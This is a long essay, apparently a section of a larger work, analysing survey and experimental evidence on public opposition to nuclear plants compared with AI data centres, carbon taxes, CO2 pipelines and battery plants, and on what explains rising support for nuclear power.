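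Suppose a table of death rates raises a voter's confidence in reactors by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a documentary about one family from Chernobyl lowers it by 6. That evening, her confidence is up 4 points overall. If both effects fade at the rates in the experiment, the next day the table still adds 2.7 points but the documentary subtracts about 4.1, so she has less confidence in reactors than before she saw either. The experiment was about products, and the effects may fade differently for reactors, but nuclear accidents do produce stories, while the public learns about deaths from coal smoke almost entirely through statistics.

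Stories also mislead people about how common things are. Zou (2024), in *The Roles of Processing Difficulty and Numeracy*, describes an older experiment in which consumers who read stories about broken refrigerators overestimated how often refrigerators fail. Consumers who read statistics made more accurate estimates.

Zou tested whether people pay more attention to the size of a risk when the figures take some effort, contrary to the usual advice to keep numbers short and simple. In her first experiment, longer figures placed after a short story made people's feelings about the risk depend more on its size, but the same pattern was not significant for the other three outcomes she analysed. In the second, her attempt to make the figures harder did not work, so the study offers little guidance for designing a leaflet.

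### What information does to support for nuclear power

In an experiment by Abdulla and his colleagues, Americans gave nuclear power a smaller share of the electricity mix when they saw its name beside the risk figures than when they saw the same figures without the name. This suggests that accident statistics have a limited effect. Newer experiments have mostly tested other kinds of information.

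*Unpacking public support for nuclear energy* (Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. The participants were 1,500 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Half saw plans for next-generation fission reactors and half saw plans for fusion plants, which do not yet exist commercially. Each person saw three pairs of plans, chose one plan from each pair and rated both.

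The plans differed in nine ways, including the plant's size, distance from the person's home, construction cost, carbon emissions and who would monitor its safety. The price of electricity mattered most. People were much more likely to choose a plan with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour than one with electricity at 20 cents. They also preferred plants at least 80 kilometres away to plants within 20 kilometres, and disliked having a private company monitor safety.

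None of the nine features gave the number of deaths or the chance of an accident, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of either. The introduction mentioned the worry that the plants might be costly and slow to develop, but not accidents or waste. Still, people's interest in price is consistent with cost-benefit reasoning. At the official American value of a life, the deaths from nuclear power cost about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the cheapest and most expensive plans were 15 cents apart.

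About 60% of participants opposed none of the six nuclear plans they rated, and 3.8% opposed all six. Few people, then, seem to have rejected nuclear power outright, though the 3.8% includes people who rated only fusion, and rating a plan on a screen is very different from accepting a plant nearby. The study measured attitudes towards particular plans, and because both plans in each pair were nuclear, choosing one did not mean preferring it to wind or solar power.

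In the same survey, people who claimed a technical understanding of the difference between fusion and fission were about 32 percentage points more likely to support a fusion plan than people who had not known there was a difference. Biten Butorac and her co-authors take this as a sign that information campaigns work, but nobody had assigned people to learn about fusion, so those who already found it exciting may have read more about it. Men, who may differ from women in other ways too, were also over-represented among those claiming technical knowledge.

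*Information Showing that Nuclear Energy is the Most Reliable Clean Energy Source* (Bisconti, 2025) reports a much larger effect from a single chart. Bisconti's firm asked 1,000 Americans which clean energy source was the most reliable. Only 30% chose nuclear power, fewer than chose solar. They then saw a chart of capacity factors, which measure how much electricity plants produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year. Nuclear ranked highest and solar lowest. Afterwards, the share strongly in favour of nuclear energy rose from 29% to 44%, and the share opposed fell from 28% to 15%.

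People's attitudes changed as well as their beliefs, but the design probably exaggerates the change. Bisconti describes no control group, so it is unclear how many people changed their answer only because they were asked to reconsider, or because the chart suggested which answer was expected. Participants heard no opposing argument, and no one asked them again a day later. Bisconti's firm has also polled for many years for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, which has an interest in a large effect.

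The chart was selective too. A solar panel's capacity factor is low mainly because the sun sets, which grid operators can predict, so a low capacity factor is not quite the same as unreliability. The chart contained nothing about safety, so if the effect is real, it supports the advice Slovic and his co-authors gave in 1985, that evidence of benefits might reduce opposition more than evidence of safety would.

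In one of two registered experiments with control groups, *Information and Support for Nuclear Power* (2025), Remes planned to invite 3,000 adults in Finland to a survey and show half of them a short factual text about small modular reactors, which are built largely in factories. The text includes unresolved questions such as waste. The outcomes include acceptance of the reactors, how certain people are of their answers, and how they would vote in a referendum. With the 400 people per group that Remes hoped for, the survey could reliably detect a shift of about 10 percentage points in the referendum answer, so it might miss a smaller but politically useful effect.

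Smits (2026), in *Correcting Misperceptions about Nuclear Energy*, planned a study in the Netherlands to correct mistaken beliefs among 100 to 150 people, such as the idea that cooling towers emit radioactive smoke or that a reactor can explode like an atomic bomb. The main outcome was how many of four questions people answered correctly before and after the correction. She expected the share of correct answers to rise by 25 percentage points on the cooling tower question but only 5 points on the bomb question. She also planned to measure support for nuclear expansion and for a plant nearby, but only as exploratory outcomes because her sample was too small to detect small effects.

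Neither registry entry includes results. Smits's survey was due to finish in June 2026 and Remes's project at the end of that year. Even a clear result from either would concern beliefs, attitudes or a hypothetical vote, since none of the experiments described here measured how people actually voted.

### The same facts in different words

Two people can also react differently to the same figures if the wording differs. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Some were told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these participants, 72% chose the first programme. Others were given the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 400 people would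 die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

Psychologists disagree about the reason. According to prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's own account, each further death feels a little less bad than the one before, so 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble look attractive. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* contrasts this with fuzzy-trace theory, in which people keep only the gist of the figures. They start with the simplest distinction, such as "some" against "none", and move on to "more" against "less" only if they need to.

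Either theory can be applied to coal and reactors. On the standard figures, replacing fifty terawatt-hours of coal power with nuclear power would save about 1,230 lives a year, but the reactors would still kill one or two people a year. A campaigner can truthfully cite the first figure and an opponent the second. A listener who keeps only the gist of the opponent's claim remembers that reactors kill people. She would need to hear about both sources together to remember that reactors kill fewer people than coal, which may be why it helped people to see all 12 environmental risks at once.

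Prospect theory describes two effects that work against each other in the choice between coal and a reactor. Coal is the certain loss and the reactor is the gamble, with a very good chance that nobody dies. People who think in terms of deaths usually take the gamble, which favors the reactor. But people also give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which makes coal more attractive. Anyone who explains opposition to reactors by framing therefore has to show which effect is stronger. The disease problem cannot settle this, because its probabilities are one-third and two-thirds, not small ones like one in 10,000.

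In Fischhoff's example, people prefer a losing gamble to a payment called a "sure loss", but prefer the payment when it is called an "insurance premium". A surcharge on electricity bills to pay for reactors could be presented either way. In all these cases, wording changes what people prefer without changing what they believe about the facts.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal and colleagues, 2022) compared moral and practical arguments against crime surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with 4,756 Americans. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people see the issue as more of a moral matter and less open to compromise, while practical arguments, such as those about cost, made them see it as less of a moral matter.

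The messages tested opposed a technology, and no one knows whether messages in favour of reactors would work the same way. If they do, a campaigner who accuses opponents of letting children die from coal smoke may gain supporters but leave everyone less willing to bargain. Germany's Ethics Commission could not have agreed on a phase-out without some willingness to bargain.

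## Whether people object to the danger or to how it is imposed

Someone who votes against a reactor may fear an accident, or may resent a company they distrust forcing it on the town. Votes on reactors cannot show which reason matters more, because both lead to the same vote. Looking at opposition to other kinds of projects can help. If people mainly dread catastrophe, they should object most where an accident could kill the most people. If they mainly object to a lack of consent, to unfairness or to managers they distrust, many should also oppose projects that could never cause a catastrophe.

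Slovic's map of hazards cannot separate these reasons, because its dread axis combines them.

### Reactors and data centres

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 1,000 American adults whether they would favour a nuclear plant in their area and, in nearly the same words, whether they would favour an AI data centre there. A data centre, a large building full of computers, uses a great deal of electricity and often a lot of water, and it can be noisy, but no accident there could make a region uninhabitable. The table shows the results (Gallup, 2026).

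| | Nuclear plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 18% | 7% |
| Somewhat favour | 27% | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 19% | 23% |
| Strongly oppose | 34% | 48% |
| Total opposed | 53% | 71% |

The 18-point gap is too large to be chance, and question order does not explain it because Gallup rotated the questions. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked about it in 2001.

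So people can oppose something near their homes without fearing a catastrophe. Fear may still matter when they oppose reactors, since a person can refuse a reactor because of meltdowns and a data centre because of noise. The questions also named different benefits. The reactor would provide electricity, which everybody uses, while the data centre would support a technology that many Americans expect to do harm. Someone who weighed only her own costs and benefits could sensibly prefer the reactor.

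In April Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources the buildings use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the rest were worried about AI itself. These are mainly complaints about harm, and hardly anyone seems to have complained that the town wasn't asked for permission. Consent may still affect how people react to the harm, but the survey gives little direct evidence that it is their main concern.

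A survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 suggests that danger matters. According to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), 52% opposed a petrochemical plant in their area and about 32% opposed a data centre. Car factories and warehouses were more popular than either. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, says people judge data centres like other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens (quoted in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026).

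The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, based on a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people judge the other three on their own pros and cons, but that when they judge a data centre they are judging the whole AI industry. If so, the Gallup comparison partly reflects what people think of two industries, and it supports the view that trust matters more than danger.

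### How a year changed opinion

The November 2025 survey and Gallup's March 2026 survey differ partly because opinion was changing quickly. The climate news site Heatmap asked American registered voters the same question four times. In August 2025, 43% said they would support a data centre near their home and 42% said they would oppose it, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and about 75% in August.

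Two other polls, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Politico's *Poll* (2026), found smaller rises over shorter periods.

| Pollster | Where the data centre would be | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near the respondent's home | 42% (August 2025) | About 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg | In the respondent's area | 49% (February to March 2026) | 61% (June to July 2026) |
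| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |

The levels of opposition differ because the pollsters asked different questions. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did. But opposition rose steeply in all three polls during a year when data centres did not become more dangerous, so something other than increased danger caused the rise.

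Annenberg's results count against the idea that opposition to data centres rose because people came to dislike AI more. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed about the same, at 39%. Heavy AI users were less pessimistic about AI, yet 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who never used it. Dislike of AI may still explain why some people opposed data centres in the first place. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a survey by a British-based consultancy, found much more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society.

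Asked about the Gallup result, Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, instead blamed "uninformed stakeholders" and poor communication. Gioino (2026), in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*, also suggests that nuclear power has had decades to become normal. If people were reacting to novelty, they should be calmer where data centres are common, but that does not seem to be the case. In 2023, 69% of voters in Virginia, which has the densest cluster in the country, said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, but the Spokesman-Review reports that a later poll found a striking drop, including in places far from the cluster. Nationally, people who live near existing data centres have much the same views as others, according to Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026),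 a poll for the environmental campaign group Climate Power.

Electricity bills are a better candidate, since they were rising over the same period. In Ansolabehere's survey, 66% of people thought a data centre would raise electricity prices. People who expected it to lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. About half of that difference disappeared after he controlled for the expected effects on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. But "quality of life" is vague enough that people who dislike a project for any reason will probably say it would make life worse, so this measure may partly reflect the opposition it is meant to explain.

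The complaint about bills is also partly about fairness. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified $4.3 billion of transmission projects, approved in 2024 in a group of eastern states, whose only purpose was to connect private data centres. Electricity customers across the region will together pay more than 95% of the cost. The regional grid serves about 67 million people, so that is around $64 each, collected over many years. Data centres raise bills more by increasing demand for power plants. But a household that would accept paying $64 for a new hospital might still resent paying it to connect a technology company.

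In Global Strategy Group's poll, voters opposed a data centre in their community by 9 points, but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Climate Power has an interest in this result, and people may give more favourable answers to a pollster than to a planning board. Still, switching to clean energy doesn't change the owner or the site, or give the neighbours a say, so the 40-point swing is hard to explain if people object only to how companies impose projects on them.

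Voters in both parties oppose data centres, which the theory of cultural cognition would not predict. Annenberg found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed them. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 42 local ballot questions about data centres and voted against the industry every time. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, reports a median vote of 77.2% for the restrictive side. Of the 38 places he could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. Opponents had often organised to put the questions on the ballot, so these places are not typical, but one party could not have won all 42 votes alone.

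Miklian also counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them adopted that year. In 256 of those counties, he found no record of a planned data centre. People there were reacting to what they had heard from elsewhere, as in Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades. Their complaints may still be right, since a cascade can spread a sound warning as easily as a false one. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a pause after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

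### Offering money

Offering people money is another way to tell the reasons apart. A large enough payment should change the minds of people who refuse a project because it would make them worse off, but it may look like a bribe to those who think nobody has the right to impose the project on them.

The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland that was a candidate site for a store of low- and medium-level radioactive waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the store, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident, with sums ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a post on the blog Solving for Pattern that summarises their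 1997 article. In a second survey of 206 people in other possible host communities, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

When the economists raised their offer to people who had refused, almost nobody changed their answer. They called this crowding out because they thought the payment had displaced people's sense of civic duty. A villager who accepts waste without payment is doing her country a service, but once she is offered money, she is deciding whether to sell. Frey argues in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (1997) that crowding out is the only effect that systematically works against the usual tendency of higher prices to increase supply.

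People could also have taken the payment as a sign that the nuclear waste store was more dangerous than they had thought. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of respondents linked the size of the payment to the size of the risk. People may not notice why their own opinions change, though, so their answers do not rule out this explanation.

The developers later offered payments to the village of Wolfenschiessen as a whole, and a majority of its voters supported the project. But the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. The village had negotiated its payments, whereas the survey had described money that parliament had decided on, so bargaining may make a payment more acceptable. The vote also suggests that people's answers to a hypothetical offer from a stranger are a poor guide to how they respond to a real one.

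Later research found that the effect of a payment depends on the project. In the United States, Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther (2001) asked people about a landfill, a prison, a hazardous waste incinerator and a nuclear waste store. Payments and other benefits raised support more for the landfill and the prison than for the two more frightening projects, for which people first wanted safeguards such as independent inspection. An earlier survey in Nevada had found that an annual tax rebate of up to $5,000 did not make people more willing to accept the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. This pattern fits dread of the danger better than objections to a lack of consent, because all these projects impose something on their neighbours, but payments failed mainly where people feared the project.

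Data centres do not fit that pattern neatly. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data centre. Asked what one-off tax rebate for every resident would win their support, these people gave a median answer of $10,000. If that median covers all 2,642, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17% to almost 60%. The institute calculates that paying it to everyone in a typical county would cost $240 million, a small part of the cost of a large data centre. However, 22% of the non-supporters would need more than $1 million.

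Heatmap got a much less encouraging answer in October, when it asked 2,500 registered voters about a one-off cash payment and most chose the option that no amount would be enough. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a median of around $10,000 among the rest, the same as in June. Opposition had grown in the meantime, and the different wording probably mattered as well, because a rebate that the local government negotiates sounds like part of a public bargain, while a cash payment sounds like a purchase.

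NorthPoint Development proposed paying $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data centre for Amazon, and some residents called it a bribe, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Elsewhere, companies have paid for an animal shelter, a recreation centre and bonuses for teachers. Neither poll can show that money lowers acceptance, as it seemed to in Switzerland, because neither included the same question with and without the payment.

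### What people would pay to prevent a dreaded death

If people mind some deaths more than others, a cost-benefit analysis could include that by using a higher value for preventing the deaths they mind more. Economists have measured the difference for several kinds of death, mostly in Britain.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) found that people thought it worth about 50% more to prevent a death on the London Underground than a death on the roads. The premium seemed to come from features of the journey, in particular that passengers have little control over their own safety and depend on the people who run the trains. The size of accidents did not explain it, because people placed no premium on preventing one disaster that killed 25 or 30 people over preventing the same number of separate deaths. This supports the idea that people care more about how they come to bear a risk than about whether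 many die at once.

Later studies cast doubt even on this premium. In *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety* (2002), Susan Chilton and her colleagues asked people to compare safety programmes for railways, homes and public buildings with programmes for roads. People placed similar values on preventing the different kinds of death, although they saw the hazards very differently. Chilton and another group of colleagues suggested a reason in *Dread Risks* (2006). Dread raised the value people placed on preventing some kinds of death, but they also thought they were unlikely to die in those ways, which lowered it again.

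Cancer is the dreaded form of death most relevant to nuclear power. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has valued preventing a cancer death at twice its standard figure. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) estimated a much smaller premium of about 21% for bladder cancer in the United States.

Premiums of this size are far too small to reverse the comparison with coal. Even if Chernobyl killed 16,000 people and every nuclear death counted twice, European coal would still be about 65 times worse. Lung cancer deaths from coal smoke would also qualify for the higher value. The two would be equal only if people considered a nuclear death about 130 times as bad as a coal death, and no study of this kind has found a ratio near that.

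People report far more dread in surveys than they show when deciding how to spend money on safety. Perhaps they are calmer when they have to choose between programmes, or perhaps they dislike something about reactors other than how the deaths would occur. Someone who objects to the lack of consent, for example, may see no reason to express that objection as a price.

### Carbon taxes, where nothing can explode

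Fear of a catastrophe cannot explain why people reject carbon taxes, because a tax carries no risk of an accident. In France, a planned rise in fuel taxes set off the Yellow Vest protests in November 2018, and the government abandoned the increase within weeks.

Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people early in 2019 for *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*. They described a tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with the revenue shared equally among all adults, giving each €110 a year. Such a tax adds about 12 cents to a litre of petrol, so a couple who heated their home with electricity would gain unless they bought more than about 1,800 litres a year.

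The economists calculated that about 70% of households would come out ahead, but only 14% of respondents expected to. About 70% of respondents rejected the policy and 10% approved of it. The economists then used each household's details, such as its heating and how far it drove, to tell people whether households like theirs would probably gain or lose. The prediction was right in about five cases out of six. Most people who already expected to lose still did after learning that they would probably gain, while people who learned that they would probably lose were much readier to believe it.

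Trust asymmetry predicts this pattern. So does motivated reasoning, if people who disliked the tax for other reasons were looking for grounds to dismiss good news. Douenne and Fabre also note that respondents may have been reasonably uncertain, because a prediction about the average household of a certain type can be wrong for a particular one. They could not separate these explanations with their survey, which took place only months after protests that had led many people to see the tax as an attack on their living standards.

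They did find that people who came to believe they would not lose were much more likely to accept the tax. So self-interest mattered, but people misjudged what was in their interest. Engineers and psychologists say people misjudge nuclear power too, but no fear of disaster caused the mistake about the tax. In Canada, where the government was already paying a rebate, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that people who learned its true size became more likely to think they were losing overall.

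French carbon taxes are the best case here for separating dread from the other explanations, but they are less useful for separating distrust from unfairness. Someone in a village without buses might believe the whole calculation and still object that people in Paris could avoid the tax by taking the metro.

### Carbon dioxide pipelines, where the danger and the taking of land came together

On 22 February 2020 a pipeline carrying compressed carbon dioxide broke near Satartia, a village in Mississippi, after heavy rain shifted the ground around it. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can suffocate people in high concentrations. The cloud drifted into the village, where cars stalled because their engines lacked oxygen. About 200 people left their homes and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Emergency crews were unprepared for such a leak, and the company's model had not shown that the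 gas could reach the village.

At about the same time, companies were planning thousands of kilometres of these pipelines across the Midwest to carry carbon dioxide from ethanol plants to underground storage. Summit Carbon Solutions, which had the largest project, went to court to cross the land of owners who refused to sell it access. It was seeking to use eminent domain, the US term for the power to take land for public use in return for payment.

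In November 2024 about 59% of South Dakota's voters rejected a law that would have made it harder for counties to block carbon dioxide pipelines. But the law would also have let counties charge pipeline companies up to a dollar per foot of pipe, partly to cut landowners' taxes. In March 2025 the governor signed a law that stopped companies from using eminent domain for these pipelines.

That law left companies free to build carbon dioxide pipelines if every landowner agreed, so it did nothing for neighbours who feared a leak but did not own land on the route. This suggests the objection was to the lack of consent rather than the danger. But the law still allowed eminent domain for oil and natural gas pipelines, even though gas pipelines kill about a dozen Americans in a typical year and carbon dioxide pipelines have no recorded deaths. If lawmakers had objected to every forced sale of land,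 they would have included gas. Many landowners objected to who would gain, arguing that a gas pipeline serves the public while Summit's would mostly serve a company collecting federal tax credits.

Even so, opponents raised both Satartia and property rights in the same meetings, and people who feared suffocation had reason to use whichever argument would stop the pipeline. We cannot tell from the South Dakota case alone which argument influenced more votes.

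The Trailblazer pipeline in Nebraska helps separate objections to the danger from objections to how it is imposed. It carries carbon dioxide from ethanol plants, but its owner, Tallgrass, converted an existing gas pipeline and so needed much less new land than a new pipeline would have. In 2024 Tallgrass signed an agreement with Bold Alliance, a group that had fought other pipelines. The agreement included money for local communities and for training emergency crews. The project met little resistance and began operating in 2025. Leaking carbon dioxide can suffocate people in Nebraska as it can elsewhere, so danger alone did not determine how people reacted. But this is only one pipeline, and Tallgrass did several things at once, so the case doesn't show which of them mattered.

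### Battery plants, where a fire came before the bans

Large battery plants store electricity for the hours when demand is high. They take up little land, and their owners usually buy or rent it, so disputes over them rarely involve eminent domain. The danger is that an overheating lithium-ion battery can ignite the ones next to it, starting a fire that firefighters often leave to burn itself out.

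On 16 January 2025 a fire at one of the world's largest battery plants, in Moss Landing, California, forced more than 1,000 people from their homes. Nobody died, but smoke spread over the surrounding farmland and wetland, and researchers later found raised levels of metals such as nickel and cobalt in nearby soil. Several local governments in California and elsewhere then paused or banned new battery plants.

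The bans came after the fire, while batteries were becoming much safer. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, counted about 9.2 failures worldwide for each gigawatt of installed batteries in 2018 and about 0.2 in 2023. Moss Landing was also unusual because its batteries were packed together inside an old power station. Most newer plants put them outdoors in separate containers, which makes it harder for a fire to spread.

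On this evidence, the psychologists are right about the public's reaction, since one memorable fire had more influence than a large and steady improvement in the failure rate. But residents' risk depends on the plant near them. At 0.2 failures per gigawatt per year, a 100-megawatt plant has about a one-in-50 chance of a failure each year, and about a one-in-three chance over 20 years. Most failures would be much smaller than the one at Moss Landing, and newer plants may do better, but it is not unreasonable to expect a fire at some point in the life of a nearby plant.

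Opposition to battery plants also began before the fire. Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento, had paused new plants a year earlier. In November 2024, two months before the fire, voters in Morro Bay passed a measure that its supporters hoped would stop a planned battery plant on the town's waterfront. They objected to the site as well as to the risk of fire. Battery plants show that danger can quickly increase opposition even where nobody is taking land. But neighbours had little say over the plants, so these cases do not show how people would react to the same fire risk if they had agreed to it.

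### A study that could separate the reasons

All of these projects differ from reactors in many ways. A data centre has a different owner, benefit and place in politics, so a survey comparing it with a reactor cannot show how much of the 18-point gap comes from each difference. The National Security Institute's experiment has the same weakness. It randomly assigned which facility people read about, which made the groups of people similar, but the facilities still differed in several ways.

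A better experiment would describe one power plant and vary its features separately. Some people would read that the worst possible accident could kill 10,000 people, and others that it could kill nobody outside the site. Within each group, some would read that residents had approved the plant in a local vote, and others that the state had overruled them. The researchers could also vary who would receive the profits and whether the neighbours could shut the plant down, the promise that raised trust most in Slovic's survey.

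A survey can test whether people object more to a plant's danger or to its being imposed on them by varying the two separately and together. Suppose 60% of people opposed a plant that was both dangerous and imposed. If opposition fell to 55% when the residents had voted for the plant and to 30% when its worst possible accident was harmless, danger would be the main reason. If those figures were reversed, the lack of consent would be. If opposition fell only when both changed, either reason would be enough by itself, and a company that fixed only one problem would not reduce opposition. The European survey of nuclear plans by Biten Butorac and her colleagues used this method but did not vary the number of possible deaths.

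A poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) found that 73% of voters supported a "Data Center Bill of Rights", which combined a right to have a say with rights to affordable electricity and open agreements. Voters who wanted only the affordable electricity could have said yes, so a survey has to vary these features separately to show which ones people care about.

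Answers about an imaginary plant would still leave some doubt about how people would respond to a real one, as the votes in Wolfenschiessen show. A government with several equally suitable sites could choose at random which communities get a binding vote before construction and which get an ordinary public hearing, then compare how many in each group accept the plant. Ministers would find it awkward to explain why only some towns had a veto, which may be why nobody seems to have tried this.

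## What moved opinion when support for nuclear power rose

Support for nuclear power has grown in the United States and much of Europe in recent years, so the side favoured by the cost-benefit argument no longer loses everywhere. That argument may have persuaded people, but they may also have changed their minds because electricity became expensive, because their party changed its position, or because they had stopped thinking about Fukushima.

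### What Americans told Gallup

Gallup periodically asks Americans whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. In March 2026, 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since the question began in 2013 (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). The table gives the share wanting more emphasis on four of the sources.

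| Year | Nuclear | Coal | Natural gas | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37% | 31% | 65% | 71% |
| 2015 | 35% | 28% | 55% | 70% |
| 2019 | 32% | 22% | 46% | 70% |
| 2021 | 39% | 23% | 49% | 66% |
| 2026 | 46% | 23% | 42% | 55% |

Support for nuclear power fell slightly before it rose. The 14-point rise since 2019 is too large to be chance, but chance could just about explain the first half of it, because Gallup asked only half its sample the question in 2019.

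Coal lost support between 2013 and 2019, when nuclear power was losing it too, and support for coal has stayed level since nuclear power began to recover. Since 2021, wind, solar and gas have lost the most support. This pattern suggests that the comparison with coal did not persuade people to support nuclear power, but it is not decisive, since the people who warmed to nuclear power may already have disliked coal.

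Americans have also become more willing to have a reactor nearby, but the size of the change depends on the starting year. Support for a plant in their area rose from 35% in 2005 to 45% in 2026. It had already reached 42% in 2006, and Gallup did not ask the question between 2007 and 2026, so nobody knows when the rest of the change happened. Strong opposition has fallen more clearly, from 44% in 2005 to 34% in 2026, though 53% are still opposed overall. Among people who want more emphasis on nuclear power, only 71% favour a plant in their own area.

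### Why Bisconti's figures are higher

Ann Bisconti's firm reports much more support for nuclear energy than Gallup does. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77% of respondents favoured nuclear energy in May 2026 and 23% opposed it. Part of the difference is that Bisconti asks about using nuclear energy, which someone can favour without wanting more emphasis on it or a reactor nearby.

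But Gallup has also asked Americans whether they favour using nuclear energy, in almost the same words as Bisconti, and still found less support. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) compares several polls, including one that Savanta, a market research firm, did in 2024 for Radiant Energy Group, an energy consultancy.

| Pollster | In favour | Opposed | In favour, among people who took a side |
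|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti (2025) | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Gallup (2025) | 61% | 35% | 64% |
| Savanta (2024) | 40% | 27% | 60% |

Savanta's figure is low mostly because a third of its respondents took neither side. With undecided respondents excluded, Savanta's and Gallup's figures are close, but Bisconti's is still eight points above Gallup's.

The samples may explain some of the remaining gap. Gallup telephones randomly chosen numbers, while Bisconti uses an online panel of people who have agreed to answer surveys. Question order may also matter. In 2025 Bisconti asked people how important reliable, affordable and clean electricity was to them before mentioning nuclear energy, which could have made them think of its advantages. Her firm's work for the nuclear industry may have an effect too, because a sponsor can influence a result by choosing which questions to pay for. Nobody has measured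 how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

Bisconti's and Gallup's polls sometimes disagree about whether support is rising or falling, and one poll always running high would not explain that. Between 2024 and 2025, support fell from 77% to 72% in Bisconti's survey but rose about five points in Gallup's. One reason may be that most people don't have strong opinions. In 2026, 65% of Bisconti's respondents only somewhat favoured or somewhat opposed nuclear energy.

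### Five possible causes

People who follow nuclear opinion usually give one or more of five reasons for the rise in support. Each implies when support should have grown and whose opinion should have changed.

| Suggested cause | When support should rise | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| People came to think reactors safer | As worry about accidents falls | People who stopped worrying |
| Energy became expensive or scarce | Soon after prices or demand jump | People worried about bills and shortages |
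| Concern about the climate grew | As that concern grows | People most worried about the climate |
| Party leaders changed position | After the leaders change | Voters of that party |
| Memories of accidents faded | Slowly, from the last accident onwards | People too young to remember one |

### Safety

The non-profit group ecoAmerica, which campaigns on climate change, has asked Americans about their concerns over nuclear power every year since 2018. Its latest results, in *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), show that support for nuclear power has risen nine points since then, to 58%. Over the same period, the share concerned about health and safety fell seven points to 73%, and the share concerned about waste fell 12 points to 72%. The share concerned about cost rose five points to 70%.

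People became less worried about safety as support grew, as the first explanation predicts. But nearly three-quarters are still concerned, and a fall of seven points may be too small to explain much of the rise in support.

Radiant Energy Group's *Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy* (2023) reports a survey of 20,122 people in 20 countries, 79% of whom were concerned about nuclear safety. Of those concerned, 40% still supported nuclear energy and 33% opposed it. The consultancy concludes that concern about safety has a fairly weak connection with support.

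The survey's own figures suggest a stronger link between concern and support. Overall, 46% supported nuclear energy and 28% opposed it. For those totals to hold, about 69% of the people who were not concerned must have supported it, 29 points more than among the concerned, and only 9% opposed it. If the 7% of Americans who stopped worrying in ecoAmerica's data also became 29 points more likely to support nuclear power, total support would rise by about two points, but ecoAmerica measured a rise of nine.

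Even the estimate of two points may be too high. Some people may have stopped worrying because they had come to like nuclear power for other reasons, as the affect heuristic predicts. The estimate also applies a pattern from 20 countries to a single country.

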